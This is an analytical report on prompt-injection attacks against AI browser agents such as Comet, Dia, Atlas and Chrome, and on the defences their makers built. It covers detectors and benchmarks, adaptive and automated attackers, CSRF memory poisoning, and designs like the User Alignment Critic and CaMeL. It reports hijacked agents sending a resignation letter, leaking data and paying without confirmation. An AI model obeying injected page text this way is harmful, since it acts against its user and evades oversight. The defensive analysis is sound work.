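Aigazine reports that BrowseSafe, Perplexity's model for detecting attacks, scored 90.4% on Perplexity's test, where 100% means catching every attack and flagging no harmless page. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.5%, both with a medium amount of reasoning. The comparison favours BrowseSafe because Perplexity trained it for this task, while the other two models were only given a prompt.

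Researchers at the security company Lasso used standard techniques to get 36% of their attacks past BrowseSafe within hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*.

### BrowseSafe++ and attacks from real pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a larger benchmark and two new detectors. Eight of the nine researchers, including Polley, list Perplexity as an affiliation, some alongside Purdue or Rutgers University. The study is therefore mostly Perplexity's assessment of its own work, though several of its results are unflattering to detectors.

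Most of the attacks come from pages that "a deployed browser agent", presumably Comet, read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages as suspicious, and the researchers added others that matched typical phrases. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages. Three large models each classified every page twice, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) for which at least four of the six votes found a real attempt to redirect an agent.

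Judging by these numbers, the classifier in use seems to have raised many false alarms. Even if it had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in nine or ten of its flags would have been correct by the stricter test. The three models may have missed real attacks in some of the rejected pages, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

Further checks reduced the collection to 32,187 real injections, and the researchers added 6,488 artificial ones from the first BrowseSafe. They left the wording of each injection unchanged but replaced personal details and identifiable content around it. Of the 38,675 attacked pages, 8,432 have the injection in the body of a shared document and 3,654 have it in an email or message, places that surveys of the public web had largely missed. The attackers' aims also look more serious than in those surveys. The researchers classed 6,887 of the injections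 as attempts to steal data, and at least 399 of these must be real because only 6,488 injections are artificial. Khodayari and colleagues had found 13 such attempts in their search of public pages. Chen and colleagues do not give the total number of pages the agent read, so readers can't calculate how often a user would meet an attack.

Each attacked page has a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection. This stops a detector from scoring well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain topics or layouts. The researchers also used the pairs in training, with a loss function, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

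```
loss = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))
```

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the detector's score for how likely a page is to contain an injection. The two binary cross-entropy (BCE) terms penalise wrong classifications of each page separately. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores at least a margin m higher than its clean copy. Because the two pages are otherwise identical, the detector learns to recognise the injection itself.

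The resulting detectors are tiny by current standards, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On HTML, the text detector scored 98.29% and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models, scored 91.55%. Its scores imply it caught about 96.5% of the attacks, nearly as many as the text detector, but it flagged 14.32% of clean pages. The text detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. The text detector did less well on accessibility trees, where its figures imply it missed about 8% of attacks.

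A second detector works on screenshots, where Brave had found Comet vulnerable a year earlier. It scored 93.32%, while the best of the four general models tested scored 78.70%. This doesn't show that the detector would catch Brave's pale blue text, because the researchers kept a page only if another model could confirm that the injection appeared in its screenshot. That filter may have excluded the best-camouflaged attacks.

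False alarms matter more than these scores suggest, because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues estimated that about 8 in every million pages on the public web contain an injection. If an agent read a million such pages, the detector, with its false-alarm rate of 1.35%, would flag about 13,500 harmless pages along with those 8. The true number could be lower, since the clean pages in the benchmark come from sites that attract injections and may look more suspicious than average. Still, users interrupted for every flag would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

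A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out a task on each attacked page and compared their behaviour with their verdicts in the detection test. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had identified the page as an attack when asked separately. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of the pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%. These results support running the detector as a separate step, because a model may not use its ability to recognise attacks while it is carrying out a task.

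Adaptive attacks produced the most worrying result. The researchers placed agents in a closed test environment with synthetic private data and gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used the injection exactly as it appeared on the original page. After each failure, one model analysed the cause and another rewrote the attack. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of tasks on which the attacker reached its goal.

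| Model running the agent | Original injection | After revision | After revision, when the goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
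| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The first column is consistent with the earlier finding that models rarely follow the injections people have left on real pages. The second column strongly suggests that this is because those injections are crude. The last column covers only attacks meant to alter files, messages or other data. These were harder to carry out than attacks meant to distort an answer, but they still succeeded on 8% and 29% of such tasks against the two most resistant models.

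The table shows why a browser maker can't rely on having patched every attack reported so far. An attacker with a copy of the browser can test and revise an injection in private, and the maker sees at most the version that works. The table does not give Comet's attack success rate, because Comet is not among the seven agents and none of the seven had a separate detector in front of it.

### The AI Agent Index's judgement of Comet

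The AI Agent Index rated Comet's autonomy between level 4 and level 5, the top of its scale. Its reviewers had seen no requests for approval and could not choose between the two levels. They also noted that users could follow a log of the agent's actions but had little chance to take over or correct it while it worked.

This fits poorly with Evoke Security's statement that Comet asks for confirmation before sending emails or making purchases. Perplexity may have added the confirmations after the reviewers tried the browser, or the reviewers may never have triggered one. In the experiment with the fake Walmart site, Comet sometimes paid without asking for confirmation, so the rule evidently either did not exist then or did not always work.

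For Comet, the index recorded a vulnerability reporting programme and technical safeguards against prompt injection, including BrowseSafe. It found no general safety framework, internal safety test results, documented isolation of the agent or third-party testing. Comet complied with standards such as SOC 2, which concerns how a company protects its customers' data, but this compliance is little evidence of whether a Reddit comment can redirect the agent.

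Trail of Bits had tested Comet in April 2025, but neither company had made the results public, so the index's reviewers could not find them. The index was therefore accurate about what Perplexity had disclosed, but it was not a complete list of what the company had done. Publishing the audit at launch, after closing the gaps, would have given customers a fairer idea of the risk and other researchers a place to start.

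### Dia's confirmations and its withdrawn feature

The Browser Company was more open about prompt injection from the time it released Dia to everyone. In the first entry of *Our latest updates on Security* (2025), dated 15 October, its head of security named prompt injection among the new risks of an AI browser and promised to publish any flaw that required users to act. The company also pays outsiders who report flaws, so it too relies partly on fixing flaws after outsiders disclose them.

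The Browser Company did not claim to have solved prompt injection. In the talk *From Arc to Dia*, its head of AI engineering, Mody (2025), reviewed the obvious defences. He said that attackers can easily escape tags that mark a page's text as untrusted. Randomly generated tags help, as does keeping the company's instructions and the page's text in separate messages. But he concluded that injections would still happen, so the product itself had to limit what they could do.

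An injection could cause the model behind Dia's Autofill tool to enter private information in a form. Since a site may read the form before the user submits it, Dia shows the proposed text in its own panel and writes nothing on the page until the user approves. Mody said the company used the same pattern for writing emails and scheduling events.

This is Brave's third recommendation, applied one step before the final click. It protects the user only if she reads what she approves. It also covers only what the assistant writes. According to *Dia Browser Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI, Dia requires approval for all write actions but not each time it reads the user's mail or messages.

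Few prompt-injection flaws in Dia have become public. The vulnerability in The Browser Company's November 2025 bulletin let a site enter full screen without notifying the user, so it could show a fake address bar. The company rated the flaw serious, but an attack using it would have deceived the user rather than the assistant.

Dia's narrower abilities probably explain much of the difference from Comet. The security company Cato Networks tested an attack called HashJack, which hides instructions in part of a trusted site's web link. Belshaw's *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon* quotes press coverage in which Cato reported that agentic browsers such as Comet could send users' data to an attacker, while more passive assistants could only show users misleading advice or malicious links. Brave's Reddit attack also requires a browser that can open Gmail, request a login code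 and post a reply on its own.

It is somewhat uncertain how passive Dia is. Adversa AI says Dia has an agentic mode that automates tasks in the browser, which goes beyond anything in the release notes. Mody said his team tried tens of strategies for letting the model operate a computer before choosing one to build into the product. If Dia has such a mode, the approval rule should still limit it.

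Dia was also vulnerable to prompt injection, despite having fewer abilities. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in Dia's tool for fetching web content, reported on 4 March 2026 and credited to Dia itself. An injection could make the assistant write private information into a web address and fetch that address, which would send the information to the attacker's server.

The Browser Company first tried and failed to detect such attacks. It then removed the tool and redesigned it to check where each address came from. An address that the assistant assembled by following a page's instructions should fail that check, however the attacker worded them. Adversa AI writes that the company withdrew the tool before its beta release, so ordinary users should never have had the vulnerable version.

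After similar failures, Perplexity kept improving its detectors, while The Browser Company, according to Adversa AI, assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to contain them. Adversa AI relied heavily on The Browser Company's own documents. Containment is easier for a browser that does less, and outsiders also had less reason to examine Dia. When Brave compared its planned agent with existing ones, it named Comet and Nanobrowser, both of which could operate web pages from the start.

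## Model training and user supervision in OpenAI's Atlas

Perplexity put a separate detector in front of its agent, and The Browser Company kept Dia from writing anything without approval. OpenAI relied more on the model itself, training the one behind Atlas's agent to ignore instructions from web pages. It also added automated monitors to catch attacks that got past the training. The rest of the defence depended on users, who could watch the agent, approve its important actions or keep it out of their accounts.

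Training and monitoring depend on recognising an attack, so an unusual one may get through. Keeping the agent signed out is a defence that works without detection, but users have to choose the setting, and the agent then can't do tasks that need their accounts.

### Safeguards from Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had developed most of these measures before Atlas, and some of them before Comet. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI published that January with its remote-browser agent Operator, describes how the company arrived at them. Without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

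OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask the user before it finalised an action such as a purchase or an email. On a set of 607 risky tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. For sites such as email services, OpenAI also added a "watch mode" that paused Operator if the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI tested the model on 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 62% of them. Adding only instructions to the prompt reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the final model was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining failures truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it.

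By July 2025, ChatGPT agent had replaced Operator, and OpenAI published harder tests in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI based the tests on scenarios from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The table shows how often each agent resisted attacks in its visual browser.

| What the agent had to resist | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
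|---|---|---|---|
| Following irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Fetching private data and then leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The last row is closest to Brave's attack on Comet, in which the agent had to open the user's mailbox to find a login code. ChatGPT agent failed a third of these tests and did worse than the version of Operator that ran on OpenAI's o3. It resisted 99.5% of OpenAI's simpler, synthetic attacks for a text-based browser. Such scores therefore depend heavily on how good the attacks are.

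The tests covered the model without the monitors, confirmations or watch mode, so the complete product should have done better. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the complete product.

### What Atlas shipped with

Atlas moved the agent from a remote machine into the browser where the user was signed in to their accounts. When Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, or opening other apps and files on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent also could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or read or write ChatGPT's memories of the user.

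These limits would stop a hijacked agent from installing malware or collecting documents from the disk. They do much less for the user's mail or bank account, because the agent reaches those through web pages where she is already signed in. OpenAI had three other measures for that:

- In logged-out mode, the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies and could not enter any of the user's accounts without her specific approval.
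- In watch mode, the agent paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, unless the user was watching.
- OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before many important actions.

Logged-out mode is the most dependable of the three safeguards because it withholds the user's cookies from the agent. Confirmations depend on the model's training, so an injection that causes the model to send an email might also cause it to skip the confirmation.

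Users could also hide individual sites from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a settings page where they could write their own rules for the agent, including when it should stop for approval. These rules went to the same model an attacker would be trying to mislead, so they were probably more useful against ordinary mistakes than against prompt injection.

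OpenAI warned in an Atlas notice that attackers might break the browser's safeguards to access users' data or act as them on sites where they were signed in, as Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported. OpenAI gave a similar warning in its launch post but explained little about how the defences worked. It mentioned "thousands of hours" of red teaming and referred readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent.

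Willison's main question about Atlas was about prompt injection. His biggest complaint, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), was that OpenAI had answered it with a July document about an earlier product. The complaint is fair, because that product ran in a remote browser that did not start out signed in to the user's accounts, so OpenAI's July tests could not show how well the agent would behave in a browser that did.

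### Stuckey's statement

The day after the launch, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on social media that OpenAI had rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions, and had added overlapping safeguards and systems to detect and block attacks. He conceded that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said he expected attackers to spend significant time and resources on it.

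Stuckey wanted people eventually to trust the agent with their browser as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. In the meantime, he recommended logged-out mode whenever a task did not require an account. He thought logged-in mode suited narrow tasks, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, on very trusted sites. He warned against telling the agent to review the user's email and take whatever action was needed.

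He also described a rapid response system to find and block new attacks. Willison liked this because OpenAI runs the service centrally and can look for attack patterns across all its users. A new attack should work only for a short time, though the system doesn't protect the first victims.

Willison was less impressed by the layers of safeguards, arguing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade" because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers can learn from their failures, which should improve their odds.

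Willison then tried watch mode on GitHub and an online banking site, but it did not seem to start on either, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. Stuckey had said the agent would pause if the user left the tab, so Atlas may still have treated the tab as active while another application was in front. That would explain why the agent did not pause, but not why watch mode did not seem to start on a bank's site. Willison's test covered only two sites on one day, but that is enough to show that users could not count on the feature at launch.

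### Flaws in the first weeks

People began posting attacks on Atlas within a day or two of the launch. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes one that uses a web page button with a hidden "copy" action. When the agent clicks the button, the click replaces the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. If the user later pastes the link into the address bar, it takes them to a phishing site. The agent only makes an ordinary click, so the model might have no hostile instruction to recognise.

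OpenAI responded to Nolan's questions by pointing to Stuckey's statement. But in an update on 28 October, a week after the launch, it gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. The release notes don't mention the published attack, though the change should stop it. Like Perplexity's early fixes for Comet, this repair came quickly after disclosure. It should also stay effective longer than a filter that blocks one wording of an attack, because the agent can no longer change what the user pastes.

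Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that other researchers changed the agent's behaviour by hiding a few words in a Google Doc that it read. OpenAI could not remove this weakness as easily, because an agent has to read a document to work with it. In its general public response, *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published on 7 November, OpenAI described its training, monitors and red teaming, and offered rewards to outsiders who demonstrated a realistic way to expose user data. It also said attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection to a significant extent, which is consistent with the surveys of public web pages.

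The security company LayerX reported a more serious flaw in ChatGPT's memory, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations. The attack had several steps:

1. The user, already signed in to ChatGPT, clicks a link to a malicious page.
2. The page makes her browser send a request to ChatGPT, and her cookies go with it.
3. ChatGPT accepts the request as hers and stores the attacker's instructions in its memory.
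4. When she next asks ChatGPT for something, it reads those instructions along with her question.

In LayerX's example, the user asked for help with a program, and ChatGPT added code that would fetch and run something from the attacker's server. The instructions applied on any device and browser where she used her account.

The attack used ordinary cross-site request forgery to put text into ChatGPT's memory, and prompt injection occurred only after the text was there. The flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser, but LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas kept them signed in to ChatGPT by default. LayerX withheld the technical details and reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its account doesn't mention a reply or a date for a fix.

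At launch, Atlas's agent could not read ChatGPT's memories, so instructions planted there should not have reached it. They could still have reached the ordinary chat panel, where LayerX's example took place.

OpenAI also posted advice about prompt injection on Instagram that weekend. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reported that some security experts still thought it was too early to trust any AI browser.

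### An automated attacker

OpenAI's most distinctive defence was to build its own attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, describes how it trained a language model to find injections that worked on Atlas's agent. It used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. The process went like this:

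1. The attacking model thinks up an injection, such as an email with instructions in it.
2. It sends the injection to a simulator, which works out what Atlas's agent would do on encountering it.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.
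5. The result of the final attack becomes part of the attacker's training, so it gets better at finding attacks.
6. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that succeed, giving priority to those the agent currently fails to resist.
7. OpenAI releases the new version and points the attacker at it.

The simulated runs give the attacker a full record of what the agent did, as well as whether the injection succeeded. An injection meant to make an agent send money may fail at the tenth step of a long task because the agent ignored the email, misunderstood it or stopped at a confirmation. The record shows which of these happened, so the attacker can change the part that went wrong.

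OpenAI also had an advantage over outsiders, who can see what the agent does but not its full reasoning. OpenAI hoped that access to this reasoning, together with its computing power, would let it find attacks before anyone else did. According to the company, the automated attacker found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had uncovered, and some of them led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

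OpenAI used the attacks to improve the model, its instructions and the monitors. It could also use techniques seen in real attacks. When the post appeared, OpenAI had already released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users in response to a class of attacks that the automated attacker had found.

The approach resembles the adaptive attacks that Chen and colleagues ran at Perplexity, but OpenAI also trained the attacker on its own results and used the successful attacks to retrain the target. OpenAI did this ten months before the Perplexity researchers published their test.

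### The resignation letter

OpenAI described one attack in detail. The attacker sends the user an email containing a prompt injection. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent opens the malicious email, mistakes its contents for the user's instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

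The user in this example had not been careless, since she had made a specific request that required the agent to access her mailbox. Logged-out mode would have prevented the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from completing her request.

In July, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before sending high-stakes communications 99.9% of the time. A resignation letter surely belongs in that category, yet in the demonstration the agent resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI did not explain whether the test environment left out confirmations or the injection got the agent past them. The July figure came from tests of ordinary mistakes, in which nobody was trying to stop the agent from asking, so it doesn't measure how well confirmations hold up under attack.

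The post doesn't give attack success rates for the old or new agent, the number of attacks found, the computing power used, or how often the retrained agent refused harmless requests. OpenAI said only that the loop was "showing early promise". It had published injection scores for both Operator and ChatGPT agent, so it knew how to measure this. Without comparable scores for the December update, readers can't tell how much it reduced the risk, if at all. Perplexity had released its BrowseSafe test pages that same month, which let outsiders check at least part of its work.

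OpenAI resumed publishing results with later models. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Most attacks on a browser agent come the second way. GPT-5.6 powered the agent OpenAI introduced as it began winding Atlas down, so the problem remained after more than half a year of further work.

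### Whether injection can be solved

In the December post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The evidence supports this claim, although the company had an interest in lowering expectations. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks in 2026 succeeded on most tasks even against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though that agent had no separate monitor.

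Like prompt-injection attackers, scammers change their methods when people learn to recognise the old ones. But a scammer usually has to persuade each victim separately, while an injection that works on one copy of Atlas may work on many, because the copies use the same model. However, OpenAI can retrain that model and update every copy, which isn't possible with the people scammers target.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, accepted that prompt injection would remain a long-term problem but doubted OpenAI's response. He told Nolan that red teaming could catch obvious failures without changing the underlying situation. In his view, browser agents first needed much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. Until then, he thought it reasonable to doubt that the benefits justified the risk for everyday users.

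Eriksen's objection is strong because an unsolved injection problem does the most harm when an agent reads strangers' text, has access to private data and can send data out. So if the problem is permanent, that is a reason to limit what a deceived agent can do, and retraining doesn't limit it.

In March 2026, OpenAI moved towards limiting the damage when an attack on its agent succeeds. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds.

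OpenAI had seen attacks become more persuasive. It gave the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a routine message about restructuring and says the assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. Such an email contains no command to ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI argued that filters which sort inputs into malicious and harmless usually miss attacks like this, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. This criticism also applies to the detectors Perplexity had come to depend on, though OpenAI ran monitors of its own.

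OpenAI's new measure, Safe Url, checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval to send it, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applied the check to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas. Like The Browser Company's redesigned web tool for Dia, Safe Url can work even if no one has identified the attack.

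Safe Url would probably not have stopped the resignation letter, because the agent sent it through the user's own mail service and the letter contained no stolen information. OpenAI still depended on the model and the user to stop attacks of that kind.

### The burden on the user

On the day Atlas launched, Willison, quoted by Nolan, wrote that its main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing". Stuckey's statement changed his mind about how much else OpenAI was doing, but not about this reliance on users. He called security decisions an unfair burden to place on almost any user. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, made the same objection in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience* (2025). He wanted independent researchers to audit Atlas before such browsers became common.

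Supervising the agent is demanding. Users have to judge how risky a site is when they choose between logged-in and logged-out mode, and even a trustworthy site can contain malicious instructions in a stranger's review or message. While the agent works, they have to notice a wrong step in time, even if the text that caused it is invisible to them. They also have to keep watching after weeks without a problem. OpenAI compared this to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

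Supervision also takes away some of the reason to use an agent, since a user who has to watch every click on her bank's site might as well do the clicking herself. In February 2026, OpenAI made the agent more persistent on tedious jobs, according to the release notes, which gave the example of going through hundreds of emails to extract action items. This request is more specific than the open-ended one Stuckey warned about, but it makes the agent read hundreds of messages that other people wrote, and hardly any users would watch it to the end.

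Asking the user is defensible because only she knows whether she wants to resign, and no monitor can determine that with certainty. A confirmation just before a rare and serious action takes a few seconds and can prevent a disaster. Dia's approval panel has the same rationale. The objection is much stronger against watch mode, which demands continuous attention, and against advice such as avoiding broad requests, which people have to find and remember.

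Atlas users had to select logged-out mode themselves. OpenAI could have made this safer mode the default for every task, with the browser asking for access to one account at a time. Users would then have needed less knowledge. OpenAI adopted something close to this in the products that replaced Atlas.

### Whether OpenAI learned from Brave

The main direct evidence that OpenAI learned from the early browsers' problems comes from Brave, which had found the flaws in Comet. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by one of the Brave researchers, claims that OpenAI "implemented several of our security recommendations" when it released Atlas, without naming them. OpenAI had time to use Brave's four recommendations, which Brave published on 20 August 2025, 62 days before the launch, but it already had something similar to each one.

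| Brave's recommendation | Closest feature of Atlas | What OpenAI had before August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the user's instructions from the page's text | Training to ignore instructions on pages | The same kind of training in ChatGPT agent |
| Check each action independently against the request | Monitors that detect and block attacks | An injection monitor in Operator |
| Ask before sensitive actions | Confirmations | Confirmations in Operator |
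| Isolate agentic browsing and limit permissions | A separate agent mode, with a logged-out option | Agents in a remote browser without the user's existing sign-ins |

The third row is the clearest case. Six months before Brave first reported a flaw in Comet, Operator was already asking users for confirmation before sending an email. Watch mode, which is not among Brave's recommendations, also dates from Operator. OpenAI can't have learned either defence from Brave's work on Comet.

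Brave may have had some influence on logged-out mode. Atlas was the first OpenAI product to put the agent in the user's main browser, so it was the first that needed a way to keep the agent from using the accounts already signed in there. Brave's attack on Comet had just shown what could happen without one. But Willison noted that ChatGPT's existing agent already offered a similar capability, and a team moving that agent into a browser could easily have thought to keep it on its own.

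The Brave researcher might know more than the public record shows, for example from talking to OpenAI's staff. But Brave benefits from being seen as the company that made its competitors safer, and OpenAI's launch post doesn't credit it. The claim may be true in the weak sense that Brave's reports gave OpenAI another reason to keep these features or explain them better. It is poor evidence that OpenAI got its main safeguards from Comet's failures. OpenAI was not really a later entrant on prompt injection, since it published test results for an agent that could take actions in January 2025, before Trail of Bits began its audit of Comet.

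### What carried over when Atlas closed

OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), which announced the end of Atlas, says the new browser features build on what the company learned from it. Among the protections in the replacements, OpenAI kept confirmations and made permission for each new website the default, but its instructions for them do not mention watch mode.

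| | Atlas | Built-in browser in the desktop app | Chrome extension | Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins the agent can use | The user's own, or none in logged-out mode | Those she makes in that browser | Her own, in Chrome | Separate ones, since 25 August 2026 |
| Asks before using a new site | Not among the launch safeguards | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Yes, by default |
| Requires the user to watch on sensitive sites | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No, it can run after she leaves |

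The built-in browser keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A user who doesn't sign in to any sites there gets much the same protection as in logged-out mode, without having to select it. However, the built-in browser's agent can download files, which Atlas's agent could not, though it may ask before saving them.

OpenAI's Chrome extension for Codex carries the most risk because it works with the accounts the user is already signed in to. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* explains that the user can allow a site for one conversation, allow it permanently or refuse. OpenAI labels the option to allow all sites "Elevated Risk". Access to browsing history has the same label and needs the user's approval each time, because a malicious page might get the agent to copy the history elsewhere. Allowing a site still doesn't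 protect against text that a stranger has put there, such as a message in the user's mailbox.

The cloud browser changed the most. When it launched in July 2026, it could not sign in to websites, so every task in effect ran in logged-out mode. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added sign-ins on 25 August, 16 days after Atlas was due to stop working. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a form. A separate model first checks the page for phishing, and the password goes to the remote browser without passing through the agent's model.

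The session then stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. By November, according to OpenAI's instructions, the agent could keep working after the user had closed her computer, pausing when it needed a sign-in or a confirmation. A prompt injection could therefore reach the agent while her accounts were open and nobody was watching. OpenAI still asks her to approve bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. Much of her protection therefore depends on the agent recognising when to ask.

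## Separate checks and site limits in Google's Chrome

Google designed Chrome's defences on the assumption that a web page will sometimes fool the agent. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, explains that the model that plans the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it has to read untrusted pages. Google still trains that model to resist attacks, as OpenAI does, but it put most of its new work into limiting what a fooled agent can do. A second model checks each action, the browser restricts which sites the agent can use, and the user must approve some steps.

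Google published the design on 8 December 2025, 51 days before it released auto browse to subscribers, so researchers could study the plan before most people could use the agent. When OpenAI launched Atlas, by contrast, it cited a safety report on an earlier product. At the time of publication, Google had not yet built everything the design described.

### The User Alignment Critic

Google gives the planning model, or planner, two defences of its own. One is spotlighting, which steers the model towards the user's instructions and away from any on the page. The other is training on known attacks. Both can fail, so when the planner proposes an action, Chrome doesn't carry it out straight away:

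1. Chrome sends a description of the action to the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that Google built with Gemini.
2. The critic judges whether the action serves the goal the user stated.
3. If it does, Chrome carries out the action.
4. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and tells the planner why, so that the planner can try something else.
5. After repeated vetoes, the planner can hand control back to the user.

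The critic never receives the page itself, so a hidden comment addressed to AI agents can't reach it directly. Perplexity's BrowseSafe has to read the attacker's text to decide whether it is an attack, whereas the critic doesn't need to recognise an attack because it checks the agent's proposed action against the user's request. The resignation letter in OpenAI's example would not fit a request for an out-of-office reply, however persuasive the malicious email had been.

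Results from Chen and colleagues at Perplexity support this separation, because a model that only approves or rejects actions should be harder to distract.

The critic's weakness is that it receives so little information. Google has not published what the description contains. If it contains only "click a button on the supermarket's site", the critic can't distinguish a harmless click from a harmful one. If it includes the button's label, a malicious site could mislead the critic by labelling a button "Continue" when it places an order. Parker writes that the critic receives no "unfiltered" web content, which leaves open whether some filtered page text gets through. More detail would help the critic judge an action but would also give an attacker more ways to mislead it.

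### The dual-model idea and CaMeL

Parker names two partial inspirations for the critic. The older, Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

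If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2` and shows to the user. The privileged model handles only the names, so instructions in the email can't change what it does next. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use.

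It also had a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Both the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps safely, but the quarantined model has to find the address. A malicious line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed.

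The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking data. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For Bob's document, it might look like this:

```
notes    = get_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=fetch(name))
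```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Because `address` comes from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before `send_email` runs, a fixed policy checks the label, so no model has to notice that anything is wrong. If the address is not one the user already trusts, CaMeL can ask her to approve it.

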